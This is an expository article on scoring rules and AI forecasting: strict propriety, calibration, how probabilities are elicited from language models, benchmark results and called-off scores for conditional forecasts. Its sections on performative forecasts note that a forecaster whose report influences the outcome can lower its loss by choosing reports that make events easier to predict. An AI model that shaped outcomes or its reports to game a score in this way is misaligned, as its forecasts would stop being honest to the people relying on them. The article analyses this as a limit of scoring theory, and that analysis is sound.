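# Unconditional or Conditional: Which of an AI System's Probabilities to Score

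## Credences, scoring rules and the ways a probability can be conditional

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happens. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the penalty is small if it rains and larger if it doesn't. The average penalty over many forecasts measures how good the forecaster's probabilities are. Meteorologists began using such rules around 1950 to check human forecasters, and evaluators now apply them to AI systems, including language models, which will give a probability for almost any question.

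However, an AI system can have several probabilities for the same event. For example, it can have one probability that a company will default on its debts this year based on everything it knows, another supposing that interest rates rise, and a third supposing that investors will read its answer and act on it. These probabilities can differ widely, and a scoring rule that rewards the system for reporting one honestly may reward it for distorting another, so an evaluator has to decide which to score.

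### Credences and reports

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), a person who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" has a credence of 0.7. A report is the probability a person or system states, and it may differ from their actual credence. A consultant who thinks a merger has a 70% chance may tell the client 95% to sound decisive.

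In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), the philosopher James M. Joyce contrasts using scoring rules to assess reports with using them to assess credences. Economists treat the score as a penalty on the report and ask whether it gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Joyce treats it as a third party's assessment of the credence, whether or not anyone ever states it. He adds that people do not choose their credences in order to score well, since "believing is not an action". An AI system trained on its scores fits the economists' picture more closely, because training pushes its reports towards those that score well.

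Credences also have to be coherent, which means they obey the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability. If someone thinks George Eliot is more likely to have written more than six novels than more than five, their credences are incoherent, and one can tell this without knowing anything about Eliot.

### Calibration and accuracy

An obvious test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events given a probability of 70% should happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained only about half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more.

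A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little, though. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Anna says 30% every day. Ben says 0% on five days, all of them dry, and 60% on the other five, three of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Joyce gives the extreme case of a person who has credence 1/2 in every proposition and in its negation. Exactly half of those propositions are true, so the person is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any truth from any falsehood.

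Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and it separates Anna from Ben. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the report r and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (r − y)²

The Brier score is a loss, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better. Anna averages 0.21 over the ten days and Ben averages 0.12. Brier's own worked example also has three wet days in ten. The forecasts in it average 0.095, compared with 0.21 for forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. Brier's published figures are 0.19 and 0.42, twice as large, because he added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain".

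Joyce also presents a result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If events are grouped by the probability they received, the average Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a discrimination term. The calibration term measures how far each group's stated probability is from the frequency in that group, and the discrimination term measures how mixed the outcomes are within the groups. Anna and Ben both have a calibration term of zero, so their scores differ only because of discrimination.

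The other common measure is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. If a forecaster says 90% and the event fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, is 2.3. At 99% the Brier score rises only to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles to 4.6, and at 100% the logarithmic score is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. Developers also use the logarithmic score to train language models on text, since the cross-entropy loss is this score applied to the model's prediction of the next piece of text.

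### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system" and announcing something other than what they thought. This property is now called strict propriety. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their credence. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956.

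For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let the forecaster's credence in rain be p and the report r. With probability p it rains and the loss is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry and the loss is r². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r affects the expected loss only through the term (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss only by reporting their actual credence, p. A forecaster with credence 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

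Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One example is a rule that sets the loss equal to the distance between report and outcome, without squaring it. The expected loss is then p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which equals p + r(1 − 2p). This is linear in r and, when p is above one half, decreases all the way to r = 1, so anyone who thinks an event more likely than not would minimize their expected loss by claiming certainty. Joyce illustrates the problem with a fair die. A person who believes the die is fair has, for each of the six faces, a credence of 5/6 that the face will not come up. Under this rule she expects a loss of about 0.28 on each of these propositions. She would expect a loss of only about 0.17 on each if she were certain of all six, which would mean being certain that no face will come up.

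The last line of the proof is useful beyond the proof itself. The algebra is the same if p stands for the true probability of the event instead of the forecaster's credence, and it then splits the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (r − p)² is error, the part that a better forecaster could remove. The term p(1 − p) is unpredictability, which is largest, at 0.25, for an event with probability one half and zero for one that is certain or impossible. One of Brier's figures confirms the sum: if the forecasters had said 20% on every one of the ten days when the frequency of rain was 30%, the loss would have been 0.44 on his doubled scale, or 0.22, which is 0.01 of error plus 0.21 of unpredictability.

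The split also shows why a raw score means little without knowing the questions. A flawless forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.25, which is worse than the average of under 0.09 for a careless forecaster who says 25% for events with a true probability of 5%. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version, in which the expected loss under every proper scoring rule is the sum of an entropy, which depends only on the true distribution, and a divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from that distribution. For the logarithmic score, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

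### What the proof takes for granted

The proof compares different values of r while holding p fixed. This assumes that the prediction cannot influence the outcome, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states that propriety guarantees honesty only under that assumption. The assumption is safe for a rain forecast, but it may well be false for a widely read forecast that a company will default, since lenders who believe the forecast can refuse to lend. Then p depends on r, and so does the unpredictability term, which a forecaster can now shrink by choosing a report that makes the event easier to predict. A forecast that influences the outcome it predicts is called a performative forecast, and the proof does not apply to such forecasts.

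The proof also assumes that there will be an outcome to compare with the reported probability. A question such as "if interest rates rise, will the company default?" may never have one. The usual remedy is a called-off score, which counts only if the condition comes true.

### Learning that something is so and making it so

An unconditional credence in Y, written P(Y), is the credence in Y on all of one's evidence, with nothing further supposed. A conditional credence, written P(Y|A), is the credence in Y on the supposition that A. For coherent credences it is a ratio:

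P(Y|A) = P(A and Y) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

The conditional probability of Y given A is the share of one's credence in A that goes to cases where Y is also true. For example, a barometer reads low on 20 out of 100 days, and a storm follows on 12 of those. Storms also occur on 6 of the other 80 days. The unconditional probability of a storm is 18/100, or 0.18. The probability of a storm given a low reading is 0.12/0.20, or 0.6.

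If someone opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle down to a low reading, the probability of a storm is still 0.18, because the needle has no effect on the weather. Researchers on causation write this probability as P(Y|do(A)), the probability of Y if someone brings A about. It differs from P(Y|A), the probability of Y when A is observed and taken as evidence.

Ordinary English marks the same distinction with the mood of the verb. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, use the standard example from philosophy. Almost everyone is nearly certain that if Lee Harvey Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did. But most people think that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, no one else would have. The supposition seems to be the same in both cases, yet the credence in another killer drops from near 1 to near 0.

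Questions put to a forecaster are often ambiguous. "What is the chance of a recession if the central bank raises rates?" may be about what a rise would reveal about the economy, since central banks tend to raise rates when it is running hot, or about the effect a rise would have on it. A system could honestly give quite different probabilities for the two readings.

### Two questions in one

"Should we score unconditional or conditional probabilities?" sounds like one question, but people use it to ask two.

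One question is which of the system's stated probabilities the evaluator compares with the outcome. Candidates include P(default), P(default | rates rise), and the probability of default given that investors will read the answer. The question arises even when nothing the system says could affect the company. If the forecasts are sealed until the end of the year, P(default) and P(default | rates rise) are still different numbers and need different treatment.

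The other concerns which probabilities to use as weights. To calculate a credence's expected accuracy, one averages its loss over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Unconditional expected accuracy uses the agent's present unconditional credences as weights. Expected accuracy given adoption uses the probabilities the outcomes would have if the agent adopted the credence being assessed, where "if" can be read either evidentially or causally. The two sets of weights are the same when the belief has no bearing on the facts.

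The two ways of weighting outcomes can give different recommendations when believing something helps to make it true. Suppose a basketball player about to take a free throw gives herself a 50% chance of making it, and confidence helps. If she came to have a credence of 0.8, her chance really would be 80%, while if she stays at 0.5 it stays at 50%. If she weights the outcomes by her present credences, 0.8 has an expected Brier loss of (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.25, or 0.34, and 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, so she should stay at 0.5. If she instead uses the chances she would have after adopting each credence, 0.8 matches her chance and has an expected loss of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.25 for 0.5, so she should adopt 0.8. The example has only one proposition, and it is clear which number to compare with the result of the throw, so the difference comes from the weights alone.

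Accuracy-first epistemology holds that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs to have, and that rules of rational belief, such as coherence, are binding because following them promotes accuracy. Its defenders disagree about which weights to use in calculating expected accuracy. Konek and Levinstein use the agent's present unconditional credences, whereas Joyce and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, take into account what adopting the credence would bring about.

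## What a language model's stated probability is conditional on

Both sides of that disagreement assume that the agent has unconditional credences, but it is less clear that a language model has any. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. Everything it outputs, including an answer such as "70%", therefore depends on the text that came before, and nobody can get a forecast from it without a prompt.

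Forecasting prompts can be long. Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI forecasters, has published the prompt its own bots received for yes-or-no questions in spring 2026. It includes the question, some background, the exact criteria for a "yes", a summary of recent news and the date. It also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

News in the prompt is evidence, so a credence that takes it into account is still unconditional. A user who begins a prompt with "Suppose that interest rates rise" is instead requesting a conditional credence. The exact wording of the question should make no difference to a credence, because it is neither evidence nor a supposition, but it often changes the probability a language model reports.

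### What the unconditional credence could be

The simplest candidate for a model's unconditional probability is the one it reports when the prompt contains all the evidence the evaluator wants it to have and no suppositions. This fits the definition of an unconditional credence, where the evidence is the training data and the facts in the prompt. An evaluator can use this probability without deciding whether language models have beliefs. However, many prompts contain the same evidence, and the definition does not specify which one to use.

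Averaging over rewordings would reduce the dependence on any one prompt. Suppose a model reports 60% for one wording of a question and 80% for another. If the event happens, the two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a single report of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is the variance of the two reports, and the same algebra holds for any set of reports and for either outcome y:

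(average report − y)² = average of (report − y)² − variance of the reports.

Averaging a model's probabilities over rewordings of a question is a good way to improve a forecast, but the average is a less convincing account of what the model believes. It depends on which rewordings the evaluator includes, and it can be a number the model almost never gives. A model that gives 5% for half of the wordings and 95% for the other half has an average of 50%, but it does not behave like someone who thinks the event is as likely as not.

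A single belief may lie behind the varying answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for one by inferring a hidden number from a model's outputs. They interpret this number as a degree of belief and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that the responses of more capable models are generally easier to predict from this number.

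Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, as a claim about internal states that explain the model's behavior in the way human credences explain ours. They find it plausible but unproven that such states exist. Some evidence comes from small networks trained on a model's internal activations, which can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. But the activations could contain information about truth without that information being a belief, and even a belief need not come in degrees.

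The remaining possibility is that a language model "has no single probability for an answer", as Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration*. They put 480 pairs of questions to the open model Qwen3.8-27B, each pair consisting of a statement and its negation, and obtained the probabilities in two ways. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1. Using the model's probability of beginning its answer with "yes", they added up to 0.74 on average, which makes the model's probabilities look too low. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the average was 1.05, which makes them look slightly too high.

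The first candidate is good enough for scoring. The evaluator fixes a prompt, and the score applies to the model together with that prompt. A stable belief of the kind Smolin and Wilder look for would give some reason to expect the model to state similar probabilities under other prompts.

### What training on text rewards

Developers first train a language model on text, using the logarithmic score. Each prediction of a next token is conditional on the preceding text, but the total loss depends only on the unconditional probability of the text as a whole. Rearranging the ratio for conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and applying this repeatedly to a text with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ gives the chain rule:

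P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂|y₁) × … × P(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log P(y₁, …, yₙ) = −log P(y₁) − log P(y₂|y₁) − … − log P(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The left side is the logarithmic loss on the whole text, and the right side is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add to 2.41. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its negative natural logarithm is also 2.41.

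So a developer using the logarithmic score doesn't have to choose between scoring the conditional predictions and the unconditional one. The Brier score lacks this property. In the same example, the squared gaps for the three tokens add up to 0.90, while the squared gap for the whole text is 0.83.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and the model's predictions cannot influence the training text because that text already exists. The model therefore scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation actually occurs.

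### Why this is not a credence about the world

The probability of a text can be far from any reasonable credence that it is true. Keeling and Street point out that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.000014. A long sentence is therefore improbable as text even if everyone knows it is true. Different phrasings of the same answer also split its probability. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each with its own probability.

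Adding up the phrasings solves only part of the problem, because people often write things that are false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a food supplement works. If it works, 90% of the posts about it say so, and if it doesn't, 60% of them still do. The probability that the next post says it works is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63.

A model that has learned to predict posts perfectly would give this claim a probability of 63%. The probability that the supplement works is still 10%, and one favorable post raises it only to 0.09/0.63, or about 14%.

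*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) asks whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the paper classes a model trained only to predict text as arational, like a toaster, because it has no standards of rationality to violate. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of such a model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions of text. Much of the training text contradicts itself, so a model that has learned it well may assign more than 50% probability to both a claim and its negation.

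Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true and can then count as beliefs. Joyce's accuracy argument for coherence then applies to the model as it does to people. It shows that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score however the world turns out. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not quite the same as what is true. They also think such a model is difficult to test, because if it contradicts itself, it could be failing to be rational or succeeding at reproducing the inconsistent text it first learned from.

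To make sense of coherence for a model's credences, they propose a definition. One asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the answers that assent ("yes", "sure") and of all those that dissent ("no", "never"), and calculates

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If the assenting answers have a total probability of 0.45, the dissenting ones 0.15 and the evasive ones 0.40, the credence is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This is itself the conditional probability that the model assents, given that it either assents or dissents. The definition also uses one particular wording of the question, so the credence still depends on the prompt. And it captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", which would differ from actual belief if the model could lie.

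### Separating claims from facts

Another approach is to separate claims from facts before training begins. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this, called the Scientist AI. Developers would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point after taking in all the data. They would never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

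The first step is to rewrite the training data. A post claiming "this supplement works" becomes a record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the supplement works. The plain form, "this supplement works", is only for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

The second step is to connect the records to the hypotheses. Whenever the data contain a claim that x, training has to include "x is true" as one possible explanation for why someone made the claim. The system must give this hypothesis a probability that helps account for the records. In the supplement example, the system would have to explain why most posts are favorable, and a supplement that works is only one explanation. A user could then ask how likely the next post is to praise the supplement, or how likely the supplement is to work,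 and in principle get a different, correct answer to each question.

This would also define the system's unconditional credence in a statement as the statement's posterior probability given only the training data. Adding a condition to the query would produce a conditional credence.

Bengio and colleagues set out what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They also consider the objection that almost all text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the system would rarely see a verified fact about everyday matters and might not learn to use the plain form properly for them. They reply that the system gets practice from estimating the hidden hypotheses, and that one true explanation can account for many separate claims, which should favor facts over imitation. They treat this as an assumption for experiments to confirm.

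### How evaluators obtain a probability

With existing models, evaluators mostly rely on the three methods that Keeling and Street describe. They can ask the model to state a number. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 out of 100 attempts, its estimated credence is 95%. Finally, they can read the probability of the answer's tokens directly from the model's output, but this requires access that companies often do not give to outside users.

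A model's stated probability is sampled at random, so it may differ on the next attempt. The frequencies of sampled answers depend on settings that the user controls, particularly the temperature T. The model gives each token a score x and a probability proportional to e^(x/T). If two possible answers have probabilities of 80% and 20% at the usual temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at a temperature of 2, though the model's beliefs presumably have not changed. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no other restriction on sampling, avoids this distortion, but they see no established mechanism that would make the frequencies match credences.

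A stated confidence is about whether an answer is correct, while a frequency or token probability is about whether the model will give that answer. A person who is 60% sure of an answer and always gives their best guess will give that answer every time. The two quantities agree only for someone who chooses answers at random, in proportion to their confidence in each.

The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this by keeping a model's answer fixed and changing only that text. Across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, the average token probability of the answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The change in text also affected how token probabilities compared with stated confidence,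 and Kim and Kang traced most of that effect to the instructions in the prompt. A plausible explanation is that a model is more likely to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the model would rate it as correct.

The prompt changed how token probabilities ranked the answers, as well as how large the probabilities were. Kim and Kang measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. The rate for token probabilities was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. Stated confidence, which was the same in both comparisons, scored 70%. Which method looks better therefore depends on the prompt, and this may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which is best. It also means that the phrase "the model's token probability" is incomplete unless the prompt is specified.

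*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation specify which signal it tests, and counts behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer as a signal. It treats stated and behavioral confidence as the signals users rely on. That is a good reason to score the stated number if the purpose is to learn whether people can trust a system's answers.

### Calibration of current models

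Training on text alone can produce good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions on models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. For each question they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This share estimates the probability that the model gives its most common answer, conditional on a prompt with five worked examples. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments in which they answered immediately, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

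The proposed explanation is based on the logarithmic loss on the whole text. If a model puts 70% on its favorite answer in a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer. Training tends to find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict before its first word how likely it is to end up with each answer. When it reasons step by step, it often cannot predict this, and calibration broke down in mathematics. Calibration also broke down in many models further trained to follow instructions, most of which were overconfident. In one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after further training on example answers, which uses the logarithmic loss, but became much worse after training on preferences between answers, which does not.

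Most people use models of the second kind and see only their stated probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that their chosen answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and reporting 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

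ffrench-Constant and colleagues present the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had reported 82.7% every time, its calibration would have been perfect and its Brier score would have been 0.143, which is worse than its actual score. Some of the scored probabilities did not come from the models either. When a model refused to answer, often because it declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book, the evaluators recorded a random answer with a confidence of 25%.

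A good overall result can hide large errors in parts of the test. Suppose a model reports 80% for every answer and is right on 95% of the questions in the first half of the test and 65% in the second. It is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but within each half it is off by 15 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.16, whereas reporting 95% in the first half and 65% in the second would give 0.1375.

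Calibration within groups compares the reported probability with how often the model's answers are correct within a given group of questions. Suppose a model reports 80% on every question and is right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on the weaker half of the questions. Its reports would be too high for anyone whose questions all come from that half. The reports may still be honest, because 80% is the right credence on the model's evidence if it can't tell which half a question belongs to. Evaluators should preferably choose the groups in advance, and the groups have to be reasonably large. If every question were its own group, only reports of 0% and 100% could count as calibrated.

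In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident about facts it had no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Questions can also be divided by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. In the African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two methods had almost the same error. An evaluator who tested only in English would have concluded that the choice of method hardly matters.

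### Forecasting real events

For questions about the future, an evaluator must also decide what information the model should have. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives each model only the question. It uses 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always reports the base rate. It therefore scores the model's probability given its training data and the wording of the question.

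*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) supplies background information from before a cutoff date and uses only events that resolved after it. A model trained with the Brier score as its reward scored 0.165 on 965 new questions. The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of them, so reporting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

In the Metaculus tournaments, developers choose what their bots read, and the bots can search for news. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots so that the bots could not copy them. In spring 2026 it compared the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier it had been −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson,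 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, and again the difference was not statistically significant. These results are for whole systems of models, searches and prompts, so they are weak evidence of what any of the models would report from the question alone.

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that the superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though it relied on human forecasts from 2024 and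 a statistical adjustment for the time since.

About half of the interest in this result comes from prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. On these, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster for the first time. But the forecasters could see the market price, so the probabilities being scored were conditional on the market's own forecast. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the AI and human forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price they received, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. A system that repeated the price would have matched or outscored nearly everyone, so the informative figure for these questions is how much a forecaster improves on the price.

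## Scoring a probability whose condition may not come true

Unlike the questions in those tests, which all resolve to yes or no, a conditional question may resolve to neither. Evaluators therefore use called-off scores for answers to conditional questions.

### The called-off score

Suppose a system reports a probability r for Y given A. If A occurs, the evaluator applies the Brier score as usual, and if A does not occur, the loss is zero whatever the report was:

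called-off Brier score = a(r − y)²

Here a is 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if Y occurs and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from betting. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces it to a 1928 typescript by Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities are degrees of belief. In de Finetti's example, someone bets that a coin will show heads if they throw it, but never throws it, so the bet is void. De Finetti later used such bets to define conditional probability. P(Y|A) is the price a person considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if A and Y both happen, pays nothing if A happens without Y, and refunds the price if A does not happen.

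In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009) describe how de Finetti made a parallel argument with squared penalties. He worried that people who bet might set their prices according to what they expected their opponent to think, whereas a penalty involves no opponent. Schervish and colleagues also credit him with the called-off penalty for conditional probabilities. Other authors credit him only with the penalty for unconditional probabilities, and *Knowledge Integration for Conditional Probability Assessments* (2013) cites a 1990 paper by Angelo Gilio for the conditional version.

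We can also view the score as an ordinary Brier score with a third possible outcome. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, give "Y given A" the value 1 if A and Y both happen, 0 if A happens without Y, and P(Y|A) if A does not happen. In the last case the reported probability equals the outcome's value, so the squared difference is zero.

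The proof that the called-off score is strictly proper is nearly the same as for the Brier score. The loss is (1 − r)² if A and Y both happen, r² if A happens without Y, and zero otherwise. The expected loss is therefore

P(A and Y)(1 − r)² + P(A and not Y)r²
= P(A) × [P(Y|A)(1 − r)² + (1 − P(Y|A))r²]
= P(A) × [(r − P(Y|A))² + P(Y|A)(1 − P(Y|A))].

The expression in square brackets is the usual expected Brier loss, with P(Y|A) as the credence. If P(A) is above zero and the report affects neither A nor Y, only a report of P(Y|A) minimizes the loss. If the report could affect A, a forecaster might reduce the loss by making A less likely.

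This result is about A as evidence. In the barometer example, an evaluator who scores storm forecasts on days when the barometer reads low will reward a report of 0.6, not the 0.18 that applies when someone pushes the needle down. Measuring the effect of bringing A about requires cases in which someone did so, preferably at random.

When P(A) is zero, every report has an expected loss of zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer one report to another. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition with a nonzero probability of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions with zero probability.

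The temperature projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes for different levels of air pollution are an example of conditional forecasts. The world will follow at most one of these scenarios. Nobody knows in advance which one, so a forecaster who expects to be scored has a reason to be honest about each scenario that might occur. But afterwards the evaluator can check at most one projection, and the score provides no evidence about the others.

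### A forecast that looks perfect until A occurs

Suppose that A has a probability of 0.1, and that Y has a probability of 0.9 if A occurs and 0.2 if it does not. The unconditional probability of Y is then

P(Y) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

A system reports 0.27 for Y, which is correct, but 0.5 for Y given A, which is far too low. An evaluator who scores only the report for Y won't detect the error, because that report's expected Brier loss of 0.197 is the lowest possible. The two reports are also consistent with each other, since both would be correct if the probability of Y without A were about 0.24 instead of 0.2.

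The called-off score does reveal the error. A report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whenever A occurs, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The correct report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.009. The difference is only 0.016, because A does not occur in nine out of ten questions and those contribute nothing.

Dividing the total loss by the number of questions whose conditions came true, instead of by the number asked, gives 0.25 and 0.09, which are easier to interpret. It also stops a system from looking accurate merely because most of its conditions failed. But it doesn't add evidence. With independent questions like this one, the average advantage of the correct report reaches two standard errors after nine questions on which A occurs, which takes about 90 questions in total. If A had a probability of 0.01, it would take about 900.

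### Scoring A and Y together

An evaluator can avoid void questions by asking for the probabilities of all four combinations of A and Y. Whatever happens, one of the four will be true. The correct probabilities are 0.09 for both, 0.01 for A alone, 0.18 for Y alone and 0.72 for neither. A system that assigns 0.1 to A, 0.27 to Y and 0.5 to Y given A would report 0.05, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.68.

| What the evaluator scores | Expected loss of the system's reports | Expected loss of the correct reports |
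|---|---|---|
| Y alone, Brier | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Y given A, called-off Brier | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Four combinations, Brier (squared gaps added) | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Four combinations, logarithmic | 0.850 | 0.808 |

Both joint scores detect the error. By the chain rule, the joint logarithmic loss is the loss on A plus the loss on Y given whichever of A and not-A occurs, so it already contains a called-off score for each condition. The error about Y given A accounts for 0.037 of the 0.042 difference, and the error about Y given not-A accounts for the other 0.005.

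However, a joint score also depends on how well the system predicts A. Suppose another system is exactly right about Y given A and about Y given not-A, but reports 0.3 for A instead of 0.1. Its expected logarithmic loss is 0.116 above the minimum, nearly three times the excess of the system that was wrong about Y given A. A user who only wants to know what will happen if A occurs would be better off with the system that has the worse joint score. The evaluator can distinguish the two abilities by reporting each part of the logarithmic score.

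Joint scoring also tests only the conditional probabilities calculated from the four numbers. A system could report all four correctly and still answer 0.5 when someone asks it directly for the probability of Y given A.

### Why accuracy-first work usually scores unconditional credences

Philosophers in the accuracy-first tradition rarely score conditional credences. The Brier score in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds up the squared gaps between a person's credences in a set of propositions and their truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Y given A" cannot be scored this way when A is false, because it is then neither true nor false. Scoring the credence in an ordinary proposition, "if A then Y", is not a general substitute, because the philosopher David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no true-or-false proposition has a probability that always equals P(Y|A).

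On the usual view, there is also nothing left to score in P(Y|A) once we have assessed P(A and Y) and P(A), because P(Y|A) is the ratio of the first to the second. Conditional credences are useful as plans for what to believe after learning something. Someone who plans to conditionalize plans to adopt P(Y|A) as their new credence in Y if they learn A.

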